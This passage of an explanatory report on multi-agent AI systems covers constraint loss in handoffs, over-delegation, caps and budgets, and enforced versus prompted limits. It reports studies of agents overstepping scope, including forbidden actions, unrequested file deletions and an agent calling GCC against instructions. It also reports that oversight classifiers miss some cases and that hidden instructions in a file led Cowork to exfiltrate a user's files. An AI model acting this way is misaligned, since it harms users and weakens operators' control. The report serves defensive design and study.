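Sol has the opposite profile. Its supervisors damaged the constraint in half the tasks, yet its workers hardly ever took a reserved action. When Sol supervised cheaper Nano workers instead, the breach rate rose to 39.5% of tasks. It was only 15.3% when Nano supervised Nano workers, and Nano supervisors almost always passed the constraint on. This comparison is the study's best evidence that dropping a constraint leads to breaches, although the two supervisors may also have differed in how firmly they told workers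 to finish. The result matters in practice because having a strong model direct cheap ones is an attractive way to save money, and tests of either model working alone would have shown a breach rate of 1% or less.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how the wording of a restriction changes in a handoff. In each of 1,296 episodes, a reviewer model correctly identified a step required before an action, such as a security review before sending a document outside the company. A second model call wrote the handoff, and an executor that couldn't see the full policy then chose what to do. When the handoff carried the restriction over directly, the restriction survived every time and no executor took a forbidden action.

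The researchers then had the handoff written in ways that put pressure on the restriction:

| Handoff | Restriction weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed over several hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed, keeping a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Restriction fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |

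Compression damaged the text most, but leaving the approval to the next agent caused about twice as many forbidden actions as compression did. The record often still lists the missing approval as something to check later, and the executor reads this and goes ahead. The fixed structure helped a great deal, which is some evidence that format matters, at least when the structure has a place for the restriction.

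The 97.2% comes from prompts that asked for these distortions, with one model response simulating all the hops, so it does not estimate how often ordinary systems lose a limit. The measure is also strict, since a handoff could count as weakened for omitting the safe alternative. The part that told the executor to stop was missing from 86.1% of the multi-hop handoffs. In a separate comparison with 48 episodes per condition, a light summary weakened 25% of restrictions and led to no forbidden actions. What the researchers call a normal handoff weakened every restriction and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of episodes.

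Sun and colleagues also repaired damaged handoffs to see which part mattered. Without a repair, executors took the forbidden action in 81.2% of cases. Labeling the issue as blocking the action reduced this to zero, but adding only the fact that approval was missing reduced it to 73.4%. This is partly because the executors were instructed to treat an explicit blocker as binding and a caveat as optional. Even so, someone checking a brief should look for the words that forbid the action, since mentioning the subject may not be enough to stop the agent that receives it.

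### From one brief to twenty

A small chance of losing a limit adds up when an orchestrator starts many subagents. Suppose each of 20 briefs keeps a limit with probability 0.95, a figure chosen for illustration, and that each brief's success is independent of the others:

probability that all 20 keep it = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

In the other 64% of runs, at least one subagent works without the limit. By the same reasoning, a limit passed down a chain of three handoffs would reach the last agent 86% of the time.

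The calculation assumes that omissions are independent, which is a poor assumption when a single orchestrator writes every brief. The same model writes all 20 briefs from the same context, often reusing the same wording. The limit will probably be missing from all of them if a summary has removed it from that context, and present in all of them if it is still there and the orchestrator has decided to include it.

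In each case in the table, 95% of briefs keep the limit on average.

| How omissions arise | Chance that all 20 briefs keep the limit |
|---|---|
| Independently, brief by brief | 36% |
| The orchestrator has the limit in view in 90% of runs and then keeps it in 99% of briefs; in the other runs it keeps it in 59% | 74% |
| The orchestrator includes the limit in every brief or in none | 95% |

The last case has the fewest runs with a problem, but in those runs all 20 subagents work without the limit.

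Xu and colleagues' results suggest that shared causes are common. In their three-level hierarchies, 71.9% of constraint losses occurred at the first handoff. If three handoffs had each had a 5% chance of dropping the constraint, the first would have accounted for about 35% of losses. For Sol, 92% of losses occurred at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task and before any worker had seen it.

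An operator can find out which pattern a system follows by comparing all the briefs from a few runs. If the briefs within each run keep or lose the limit together, reading one brief from a new run is a fairly good check on the rest. If the omissions are scattered, a correct first brief is little evidence that the other 19 are correct, and someone has to read them all.

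## Controlling how many subagents an orchestrator starts

Every subagent needs a brief, so an orchestrator that starts fewer subagents has fewer chances to leave out a limit and gives an operator less to check. But orchestrators have often started far more subagents than the work required, as Anthropic reported in June 2025 when it explained how it had built Claude's Research feature.

### Anthropic's research system

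In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent plans the research and starts subagents that search in parallel. According to the company's list of early mistakes, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025), agents started 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted each other with too many updates. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's account, also reports that a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage led subagents to duplicate each other's work.

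Anthropic's main remedy was to rewrite the prompts. It gave the lead agent rules for matching effort to the query, which another summary, *Parallel Subagents Unlock Research Scale*, lists:

| Query | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Comparison | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents with divided roles | No set number |

Under these rules, a simple fact takes at most 10 tool calls. Fifty subagents making only three calls each would use 150.

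The rules require the orchestrator to classify the query before it has done any research, and they set no upper limit on the number of subagents for complex research. An orchestrator that mistakes a simple question for a complex one is therefore allowed to start more than ten subagents.

How hard a question sounds is also a poor guide to how many agents it needs. Anthropic's example of a good use for subagents was finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Each company's board is easy to look up, but there are dozens of companies, and the searches don't depend on each other. The multi-agent system found the answers, while a single agent searching one company at a time failed.

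Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. But by Anthropic's figures, a multi-agent system typically uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. Part of the fifteenfold increase therefore comes from using an agent at all, and delegation raises token use by a factor of a little under four, assuming the two averages come from similar tasks.

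That difference also makes the 90.2% gain harder to interpret. ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude* reports that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, so some of the gain may have come from using more tokens. A single agent with four times its usual number of tokens might have closed part of the gap. A fair test of delegation would give both systems the same number.

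### The tendency in later models

The problem didn't end with the 2025 system. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that a later model, Opus 4.6, has a "strong predilection for subagents" and may start them to explore code when a single text search would be faster. It also says that Anthropic's latest models delegate appropriately without explicit instruction, but the specific warning is the better guide for Opus 4.6, at least.

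According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, which multiplies cost and time on small tasks. Anthropic also says it coordinates teams well and rarely lets agents overwrite each other's work, so a model can be good at managing subagents and still start too many.

Anthropic's guides to the Fable models describe different problems from one version to the next. Anthropic says Fable 5 starts parallel subagents more readily than its predecessors, but recommends using them often, with clear guidance on when to delegate. The problem listed in *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* is a lead agent that sits idle while its subagents run. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* again lists sessions that start more subagents than the task needs.

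None of these statements gives a rate, and "more readily than earlier models" has no fixed baseline. They are good evidence that developers still run into the problem, but they don't show whether it is growing. A model would also delegate more readily if it had learned to delegate in more of the cases where delegation helps.

An old prompt sometimes causes an orchestrator to start too many subagents. The 2025 research prompt required that the lead agent "MUST" create multiple subagents in parallel, typically three, unless the query was straightforward. Anthropic now warns that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so forceful wording that made earlier models use a tool can make these models overuse it. Starting a subagent is a tool call, so a prompt that worked in 2025 could cause excessive delegation in a newer model. An operator can easily check the prompt for such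 wording before changing anything else.

Users can also ask for more delegation than they realise. Willison (2026) told Claude Code to use its judgement to choose a cheaper model for all coding tasks and run it in a subagent, and Claude Code saved this preference in a memory file. If a later session starts a subagent for a one-line edit, it may be following that saved instruction, and an investigator who reads only the latest request will miss the reason.

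### Measurements and anecdotes

The clearest measurement of unnecessary delegation comes from *Claude Codeに「サブエージェントを使って」と書くのはやめよう*, for which the developer yunany90 ran Claude Code 288 times on search tasks. Asking for subagents turned up the same amount of material and raised the cost by up to 221%. These results come from one person's tasks, and they show the effect of a user requesting subagents, not how often a model starts them unasked.

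Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes comparisons across several business deployments. A single agent with skills, which are instructions it loads only when needed, frequently produced better results than designs with subagents, and was often cheaper and faster per task.

Developers in these businesses caused much of the excess by giving each team or type of problem its own subagent. One customer-facing agent had a dozen specialists, which slowed it down and made a consistent tone hard to maintain. Limiting how many subagents the orchestrator may start wouldn't fix this kind of design, because the developers have built the delegation into it. Anthropic recommends merging such subagents into the main agent unless a crowded context measurably hurts performance, tasks can run in parallel, or one agent performs poorly with too many tools or conflicting instructions.

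Using more agents doesn't always cost more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports Anthropic's results for a system in which Fable 5 plans the work and cheaper Sonnet 5 agents do it. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, this system reached 96% of Fable 5's solo performance at 46% of the cost. So an operator can't reliably judge waste from the number of subagents without also considering what each one costs. But this arrangement may lead to more breaches of user restrictions. Xu and colleagues found far more of them when a strong model directed cheap workers than when either model worked alone.

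Reports from individual users show how large runs can get, but they give little evidence of how many subagents are too many. *79 Claude Code subagents shared one git checkout with no worktrees* (rulestack, 2026) describes 79 subagents running under one session in about two hours. The developer worried that the subagents might collide when writing to the same copy of the code, and made some writes wait their turn. The work may well have needed 79 subagents.

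Another developer, rbartoli, built *agent-usage-guard*, which counts agents across all of a user's Claude Code sessions and holds large batches of new ones until the user responds. Counting across sessions matters because three sessions can together use up a shared allowance even if each stays within its own limit.

Focusing on the number of agents can also distract from a bad division of work. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents* describes an Anthropic project in which 16 agents worked on a C compiler and tested it by compiling an operating system kernel. Every agent hit the same bug, so 16 were no more use than one. Cutting the team to eight would have halved the waste but left all eight stuck on that bug. The developers instead had each agent compile a different set of files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, an established compiler. If the kernel failed to start, the bug probably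 involved that agent's set of files. This let the agents work on different bugs.

An operator who suspects excessive delegation can count the calls that start subagents in their own system. Anthropic's Agent SDK records these calls under the name "Agent", or "Task" in older versions, so Anthropic advises developers to search for both. To check whether the subagents were useful, the operator can repeat a sample of tasks with delegation switched off, which Claude Code users can do by denying access to the Agent tool. If the results are as good and the runs are no slower, the subagents weren't needed.

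### Written criteria

The simplest control is an instruction about when to delegate. For Opus 5, Anthropic suggests allowing subagents only for large, independent tasks that can run in parallel. Under the suggested instruction, the agent should not delegate anything it could finish in "a handful of tool calls", and should use one subagent if one is enough. In its guide to subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic considers a task a strong candidate for delegation if it involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent parts.

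The code editor Zed has similar rules. In *agent*, a change to the editor's instructions, Brandt tells models not to delegate work they could do with one or two tool calls, or to start several subagents on the same unresolved problem unless each new assignment is genuinely different. If subagents edit code, the orchestrator should give them separate files.

Zed's previous instructions already included the rule about one or two tool calls. Brandt expanded the guidance because the new wording seemed to work better with models other than Opus, and called the first experiments promising. This is a developer's impression from early testing, without counts of how much the behaviour changed.

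These thresholds don't match. A job that takes four tool calls passes Zed's test but probably fails the one for Opus 5. Operators therefore have to find a suitable threshold by testing different ones on their own tasks.

Advice on checking work is also inconsistent. In the Claude Code guide, Anthropic recommends having an independent subagent review changes before the user commits them, and Zed's instructions list reviews among the good uses of delegation. But the suggested prompt for Opus 5 forbids using subagents to double-check the agent's own work. Anthropic says that Opus 5 already verifies its work without being told to, and that removing extra verification instructions saves tokens with no loss in quality. If that is right, the general advice is out of date for this model. The claim should still be tested on a few known bugs, because catching one serious error may justify many unnecessary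 checks.

Of these controls, only written criteria address whether a subagent is worth starting. Their weakness is that the orchestrator applies them to its own decisions, and a model that tends to delegate may also tend to classify tasks as large and independent.

The criteria can also fail to reach every agent that needs them. A rule in the orchestrator's system prompt doesn't apply to a Claude Code subagent that can start others, so the project's instruction file is a better place for it. Claude Code adds its own delegation instruction for Opus 5 only when developers use its standard system prompt, so those who write their own have to supply one.

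### Caps on depth and on concurrent agents

The surrounding program enforces a cap by refusing or delaying any call that would exceed it, so the cap doesn't depend on the orchestrator's judgement. Two common caps limit how many levels of subagents there can be and how many agents can run at once.

Suppose each agent may start five others, to a depth of three. The first agent is at depth zero. It starts five subagents, which start 25, which start 125:

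total agents = 1 + 5 + 5² + 5³ = 156

Every agent has kept to its own limit, as with the cap of three helpers in the invoice example. The table shows how the total changes with depth and the number of helpers per agent.

| Helpers per agent | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 |

Lowering the depth from three to two removes 125 of the 156 agents, or 80%. In Claude Code, `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH` sets this limit. A depth cap is very effective against subagents that keep delegating, but it doesn't limit how many subagents one agent can start directly. With a depth of one, an orchestrator could still start 50 subagents for a simple query.

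A cap on concurrent agents limits how many work at the same time. Suppose each subagent in the example takes ten minutes, then starts its five helpers and finishes without waiting for them. With no cap, all 155 subagents finish in 30 minutes. If only eight can run at once and the rest wait, the run takes at least three hours and 20 minutes. Either way, the same 155 subagents do the same work and use the same number of tokens.

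Slowing the run down helps somewhat, because it gives an operator more time to notice the growth and stop it. It also protects shared resources, such as a test server that can't handle 125 agents at once.

The effect also depends on what the program does with a request above the cap. If it rejects the request, the total falls only if the agent does the work itself rather than asking again later. If it queues the request, the run can stall when agents waiting for their helpers still count towards the cap. In the example, five subagents at depth one and three at depth two would fill all eight places, and if all eight were waiting for helpers that couldn't start, the run would stop making progress.

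The open-source agent program OpenClaw has defaults close to this example. They allow a depth of five, five active children per agent and eight concurrent agents overall. If every agent started exactly five others, the full tree would contain 3,906 agents. The total could be even higher, because the limit of five counts only active children.

Operators also need to check that a cap is in force. *Add configurable agent spawn depth*, a change to what appears to be the code of OpenAI's Codex, replaced a fixed depth of one with an adjustable setting. A separate setting limits the number of concurrent agents, but the code enforces no limit if that setting is left blank. Older versions of Claude Code lack its subagent caps, so Anthropic tells developers to update before using Opus 5.

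### Limits on turns and spending

A turn limit restricts how long one agent can work. In the Agent SDK, it counts the turns in which the agent uses a tool. Anthropic gives an example in which an agent runs the tests, reads two files, and then edits one and reruns the tests. A limit of two turns would stop the agent after it had investigated the problem but before it made the edit.

With a turn limit on each subagent, the total number of turns allowed also grows with the number of subagents. At 20 turns each, the 155 subagents in the example could still take 3,100 turns. When a subagent reaches its limit, Claude Code returns its output marked as partial, and developers can resume the subagent from there. The orchestrator has to treat that output as unfinished, or an expensive run will end in an incomplete answer.

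A spending limit is the most direct protection against a large bill. The Agent SDK's `max_budget_usd` option stops the loop once spending reaches a set amount. If each of the 156 agents cost 40 cents, the full run would cost $62.40. A $10 budget would pay for 25 of them: the first agent, its five subagents and 19 of the next 25.

The user might get very little for that $10, because the run could stop while subagents are still searching, before the orchestrator has combined any results. The budget also limits useful work and waste equally, whether the $10 goes to one difficult investigation or to 25 copies of an easy one. If the program checks spending only between turns, a run with many active agents could also go somewhat over the limit before they all stop.

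None of these settings directly caps the total number of subagents. An operator can approximate a cap by setting the depth to one and the budget low, or can turn delegation off for tasks that don't need it.

### Whether over-delegation breaks a specification

Starting 50 subagents for a simple question is poor judgement, but it breaks a specification only if someone set a limit. In the invoice example, starting a fourth subagent breaks the task specification because the user set a cap of three. If the user sets no cap but the developer's prompt contains Anthropic's effort rules, starting 50 for a simple question breaks the orchestrator's role specification.

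Anthropic's early research agents probably belong in the last group, since the company responded by writing the rules they had lacked. But if Opus 5 delegates more readily than its predecessors under the same instructions, the model itself is also part of the cause. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5 can widen a task by itself, so some extra subagents may be working on steps that nobody requested.

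An operator can separate the two causes by running the same request several times with and without an explicit cap and counting the subagents. If the orchestrator stays within the cap, the problem was a gap in the instructions. Similarly, Claude Code stopped overstepping in Qu and colleagues' tests once the prompt stated the authorised scope. If the orchestrator exceeds a clear cap, it is disobeying its instructions, and the operator should enforce the limit outside the prompt.

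For this test, the cap has to be clear enough for reviewers to judge whether it was followed. Anthropic's suggested wording for Opus 5 includes the instruction "keep spawn counts low". That may well reduce the number of subagents, but two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether six is low. "Start no more than three subagents in total, including any that they start" is much easier to judge.

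None of MAST's 14 failure modes names over-delegation. An annotator reading traces of Anthropic's early system would have to spread its problems across several labels:

| Behaviour | Closest MAST mode | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 50 subagents for a simple query | 1.1 or 1.2, disobeying the task or role specification | Only if the user or developer had set a limit |
| Searching endlessly for sources that don't exist | 1.5, unaware of termination conditions | Well |
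| Several subagents doing the same search | 1.3, step repetition | Partly, because the mode covers steps already completed and these searches may run at the same time |
| Distracting each other with updates | 2.3, task derailment | Only if the work drifts from its objective |

A run with 50 unnecessary subagents could therefore reach the right answer and receive no label. The omission is understandable, because most of the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied have a fixed set of agents with little opportunity to start dozens more. But it means that MAST's percentages can't be used to estimate how common over-delegation is. Anyone who labels traces from a system with an orchestrator should separately record the number of subagents and any limit on it.

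## Writing limits into prompts and building them into the system

A developer can tell an agent not to change files outside the billing folder, or can make those files read-only. The instruction works only if the agent follows it. Read-only permissions work even if the agent ignores the instruction, but a system can only enforce limits that software can check. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same distinction between prompts and training, which shape what an agent tends to do, and sandboxes and access controls, which set what it can reach.

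Developers often leave a limit in the prompt when code could enforce it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found that in real agent systems, 67% of the constraints at the prompt stage are only requests, and the program never checks whether the model complied. In 27 systems, 268 of the constraints stated only in prompts concerned form, such as the length of a list, which code can always check.

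### A brief for the failing test

According to Anthropic, agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs. The table shows what such an input could look like for a subagent in the invoice example.

| Part | Line in the brief | Can software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find out why the invoice test fails and fix the cause. | No. Software can run the test but can't tell whether the fix is a good one. |
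| Boundaries | Change files only in the billing folder. | Yes, by making everything else read-only. |
| | Don't change the test. | Yes, by making the test file read-only. |
| | Add no new dependencies, and don't copy in outside code. | Partly. Software can block installations and network access, but a reviewer has to look for copied code. |
| | Don't start other agents. | Yes, by withholding the tool that starts them. |
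| | If the fix needs anything these rules forbid, leave the files unchanged and report why. | Partly. Software can refuse the edit but can't guarantee a useful report. |
| Output | State the cause and list every file you changed. | Partly. Software can compare the list with the actual changes. |
| Stopping rule | Stop editing when the test passes, when the orchestrator says so, or after 20 turns. | Yes, by withdrawing write access at that point. |

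The user didn't explicitly state two of these boundaries. The ban on starting other agents is meant to keep the number of helpers within the user's cap of three. The rule about the test follows from the request, because a subagent could otherwise make the test pass by weakening it.

The instruction on what to do when a fix would break the rules matters most when the fault really is in the date library. Without it, the subagent must either fail at its objective or break a limit. *ScopeBench* (2026) builds its tasks around this conflict. An agent can produce the requested result only by going outside the stated scope, so completing the task proves a violation. Failing the task doesn't show that the agent stayed within scope, because it may have tried to break the limit without success. An operator could build a similar test by planting a fault in the date library that no change to the billing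 code can work around.

The list of changed files gives the orchestrator something to check, and it may also help the agent keep to the ban on edits if the context grows long. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that models kept following instructions to produce something but became less reliable at following prohibitions. The test used arbitrary rules about format and style, so a ban on editing files may hold up better. It is still sensible to pair a prohibition with something the agent has to produce. A read-only folder blocks edits even if the agent forgets the ban.

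### Why some lines can't be enforced

The third column of the table follows a result in computer security, which *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) applies to agents. In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce exactly the "safety properties", which are rules that some bad thing must never happen. An edit to the date library happens at a definite moment, so the monitor can halt the run just before it. The monitor can't enforce "fix the test" this way, because at any point in the run the agent might still succeed, and halting it would only guarantee failure. A monitor that can also suppress or insert actions can enforce more rules than one that can only halt.

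The result assumes that the monitor can recognise a violation. A program can easily compare a file's path with a permitted folder, but it can't easily tell whether 40 lines of code came from an outside library.

Operators who already keep rules in a project's instruction file may be able to turn some of them into executable checks. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that does this. Some of the checks intercept commands, some analyse the source code, and some examine the project's architecture, partly with a language model's judgement. The tool is for clear rules that agents disobey. A vague rule needs rewriting first, because neither a program nor a subagent can determine what its author meant.

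### Tests of stated and enforced limits

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the two approaches. It tested three small models on 200 tasks designed to tempt them into using a forbidden tool. In one task, a user claims to be the chief financial officer and tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund. The models saw either all the tools with no guidance, all the tools with a list of the permitted ones and a ban on the rest, or only the permitted tools.

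| Model | Forbidden tool chosen, no guidance | Limit stated in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that the system never offers and would refuse to run. The middle column is the main finding, but it probably overstates how often these models would disobey in practice, because the test forced them to call a tool every time. Uppala also ran a version in which the models could decline. With the limit stated only in the prompt, Haiku made no call in 99% of the cases where no permitted tool could do the job, while Llama made none in 13%. Haiku may simply have been reluctant to use tools, though, as it completed only 19.3% of the permitted requests in the same condition.

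Compared with the written rule, filtering the tool list raised Llama's success rate on permitted work from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The filter also doesn't protect against an agent that delegates to another agent with broader permissions. This is a serious gap in a system with subagents, because an orchestrator without write access to the date library could still have a subagent with that access change it.

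Qu and colleagues tested agents on ordinary coding tasks. Stating the authorised scope nearly eliminated oversteps in the small paired set described earlier, reducing them by 17.1 percentage points. The reduction was only 2.6 points in the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied other features of the task. The choice of agent program made a larger difference. With the same Sonnet 4.6 model, agents overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

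Qu and colleagues attribute that gap to OpenHands' permission policy. OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, so the gap didn't come from OpenHands doing less work. But the two programs also differ in their prompts and tools, and the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. Running one program with and without its permission checks would be a cleaner test.

Better information can also help an agent stay within bounds. In *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026), a pilot study with 40 tasks, agents made 22 unnecessary edits when they were given an explicit description of the role each part of the project played in the change, compared with 56 without it. The description also helped them find the right work, as they missed 34 necessary edits instead of 62 and produced 18 acceptable patches instead of 9. However, they still made too many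 unnecessary edits for a description alone to enforce a limit that must not be broken.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that many oversteps are failures to control actions, and that better prompts won't fix them. In the paper's file-management tasks, GPT-5 deleted files it had not been told to delete in 24% of cases in one agent program and 16.5% in another. Giving agents purpose-built tools and written guidelines reduced misbehaviour by 52% in the first program and 32% in the second. These figures are for the tools and guidelines together, so they don't show that the tools caused the reduction.

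The kind of control that helps also depends on the problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) studied agents that each served a different user and shared something, such as a group food order. Preventing the agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results when the agents shared a budget.

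### What happens after a refusal

A system that blocks an action also needs a rule for what the agent may do next. *AgentLTL* (2026) defines four responses to a broken rule: log a warning and carry on, block the action and warn the agent, block it but halt the run after repeated attempts, or halt at once. The third is a reasonable choice for the invoice example. A subagent that tries to edit the date library may be mistaken about the folder, and an error message gives it a chance to report the problem. If it keeps trying after that, it is unlikely to do anything useful.

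Blocking an action can even help the agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks before each action raised task success on its benchmark, because the blocked actions would have left the data in a state the agent couldn't recover from.

Asking a person to approve each action is less reliable than it sounds, since Claude Code users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing this step with a classifier, a model that judges risky actions before they run. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

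In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

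Delegation makes it harder to judge whether the user has consented to an action. A subagent receives the orchestrator's brief in place of the user's message, so any action in the brief looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates and again when the subagent returns its work. The first check can block the delegation, but the second can only attach a warning.

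These checks would probably miss the invoice breach. "Find out why the invoice test fails and fix it" fairly describes what the user wanted, so the first check is unlikely to flag the missing limit. Auto mode also lets agents edit files inside the project without a classifier check, and the date library is inside the project. An operator who wants to protect the library has to set a narrower rule.

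That rule has to cover every way of changing a file. If it applies only to the agent's editing tool, the agent can still change the library with a shell command. Claude Code's sandbox lets users set allowed and denied paths for shell commands, and Anthropic says any process those commands start inherits the same restrictions. Anthropic's Cowork product also offers folders where an agent can read and write files but not delete them.

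An enforced limit can also work as designed and still be the wrong limit. Cowork allowed network traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which it needs to run. Someone outside the company showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's files to another customer's account on those servers. Anthropic concluded that allowing an agent to reach an address also allows it to use everything available there. By the same reasoning, giving an agent access to a billing folder also gives it access to any deployment script in that folder.

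### MAST's repair experiments

Cemri and colleagues tried both approaches on ChatDev and AG2. They rewrote the agents' prompts in one version and changed the topology in another, keeping the underlying model the same.

| System and tasks | Original | New prompts | New topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding problems) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
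| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths exercises | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 maths exercises | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

ChatDev's new prompts gave the chief executive agent the final say, but none of the prompts that Cemri and colleagues published forbids other agents from ending a conversation. The new topology built a stopping rule into the program itself. Work now loops back through the agents until the chief technology officer agent confirms that it satisfies every review, or until the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds.

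On the 32 programs, ChatDev went from 8 successes to 11 with the new prompts and 13 with the new topology. These gains are too small to rule out luck. Even if the new topology solved every task the original had solved, plus five more, the usual test for paired results would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. For the new prompts, the lowest possible p-value is 0.25. The two new versions differ by only two tasks, which is very little evidence that building in a rule works better than stating it.

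The source of the larger gain is also unclear. The main text attributes it to a step that verifies the program against the task's high-level objective, while the appendix describes the change in topology. These may be the same change, because the technology officer's approval is a kind of verification. But the loop also gives the agents more attempts, so a developer who added only a final check might not get the same improvement.

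The AG2 experiment is larger, with six repetitions for each version. The new prompt added a section on verifying the answer. The new topology divided the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. Cemri and colleagues report that with GPT-4, the gain was significant for the prompt but not for the topology (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both gains were significant (p = 0.03).

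The p-value of 0.03 comes from a Wilcoxon test, which compares results by rank. If the test was the version for paired results, 0.03 is the lowest p-value that six repetitions can produce, and the new version did better in all six. That would make the improvement consistent, but the repetitions seem to use the same 200 exercises, so they provide less evidence about how it would carry over to others.

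The prompt's gain, too, may come from something other than verification, because the new prompt also told the agents to answer "None" when a problem lacks necessary data. The original didn't mention this. At least some of AG2's exercises lack such data, including the gift ribbon question described earlier. However, the verifier in the new topology had the same instruction, and that version barely improved with GPT-4.

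None of these figures measures obedience to limits, because a ChatDev run that ignored a limit but still produced a working program would count as a success. The judge model found fewer MAST failures after both changes, but the label for disobeying the task specification also covers missing features. Role prompts may do even less in other settings, as Pitre and colleagues found that explicit roles had no detectable effect in debates.

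### What a check has to cover

Many of the verifiers that Cemri and colleagues examined made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, even when their prompts asked for thorough ones. Cemri and colleagues recommend checking both low-level correctness and the high-level objective. Limits on scope need separate checks, because an out-of-scope edit to the date library can still compile, pass the test and achieve the objective.

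The simplest such check compares the project before and after the run and rejects any changed file outside the billing folder. It needs no language model and doesn't rely on the subagent's report. Do and colleagues use comparisons like this, but they had to exclude temporary files that programs create while running and inspect some other changes by hand. An operator should expect similar false alarms at first.

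Comparing snapshots of the files from before and after a run won't reveal a forbidden edit if the subagent changes the library, runs the test and then restores the original. Qu and colleagues therefore combined snapshots with two records of the agent's actions. One captures shell commands. The other captures the agent's use of its built-in tools for reading and editing, because these don't go through the shell and a monitor that watched only the shell could miss the edit.

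The timing of a check also matters, because a check at the end can reject an edit but can't recover a deleted database. If each subagent works in its own copy of the project, the operator can wait to check its changes until it asks to merge them, since any overstep before then affects only the copy. Actions with effects outside the copy, such as sending an email or changing a live system, need a check before they happen.

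### How large teams are bounded in practice

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the 16-agent compiler project in more detail. The project had no orchestrator and no permission prompts. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in its own container, an isolated environment, and merged its changes into a shared version. One agent once accidentally killed the process that kept it running, but this ended only its own loop.

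An agent claimed a task by writing a file named after the task in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system Git accepted the first claim and the second agent had to choose another. This prevented duplicate claims, but not the duplicate work on the kernel bug that blocked all 16 agents.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the check on their work is flawed. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic tests that prevented this.

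The project also allows a small, unplanned comparison of stated and enforced limits. The agents never had internet access, and that limit held. Carlini had also asked for a compiler written from scratch with no dependencies. The agents couldn't make the code for one early stage of starting Linux small enough, so their compiler calls GCC, an existing compiler, for that stage. Carlini calls this cheating. GCC was available because the tests used it, so only the wording of the request ruled it out.

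Anthropic's Fermat project produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 and published it in September. The project had to keep dozens of agents on the same plan for 11 days. In the early attempts, according to Anthropic, agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of every statement to prove and the statements it depends on. The graph showed agents which statements were ready to work on, and storing each statement in a separate file kept them from overwriting each other's work.

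Each statement was in effect a brief with a precise objective and a clear stopping rule, since the proof checker Lean either accepts a proof or doesn't. A false statement would still have wasted an agent's time. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Similarly, an agent could check an orchestrator's briefs against the user's request before any subagent starts.

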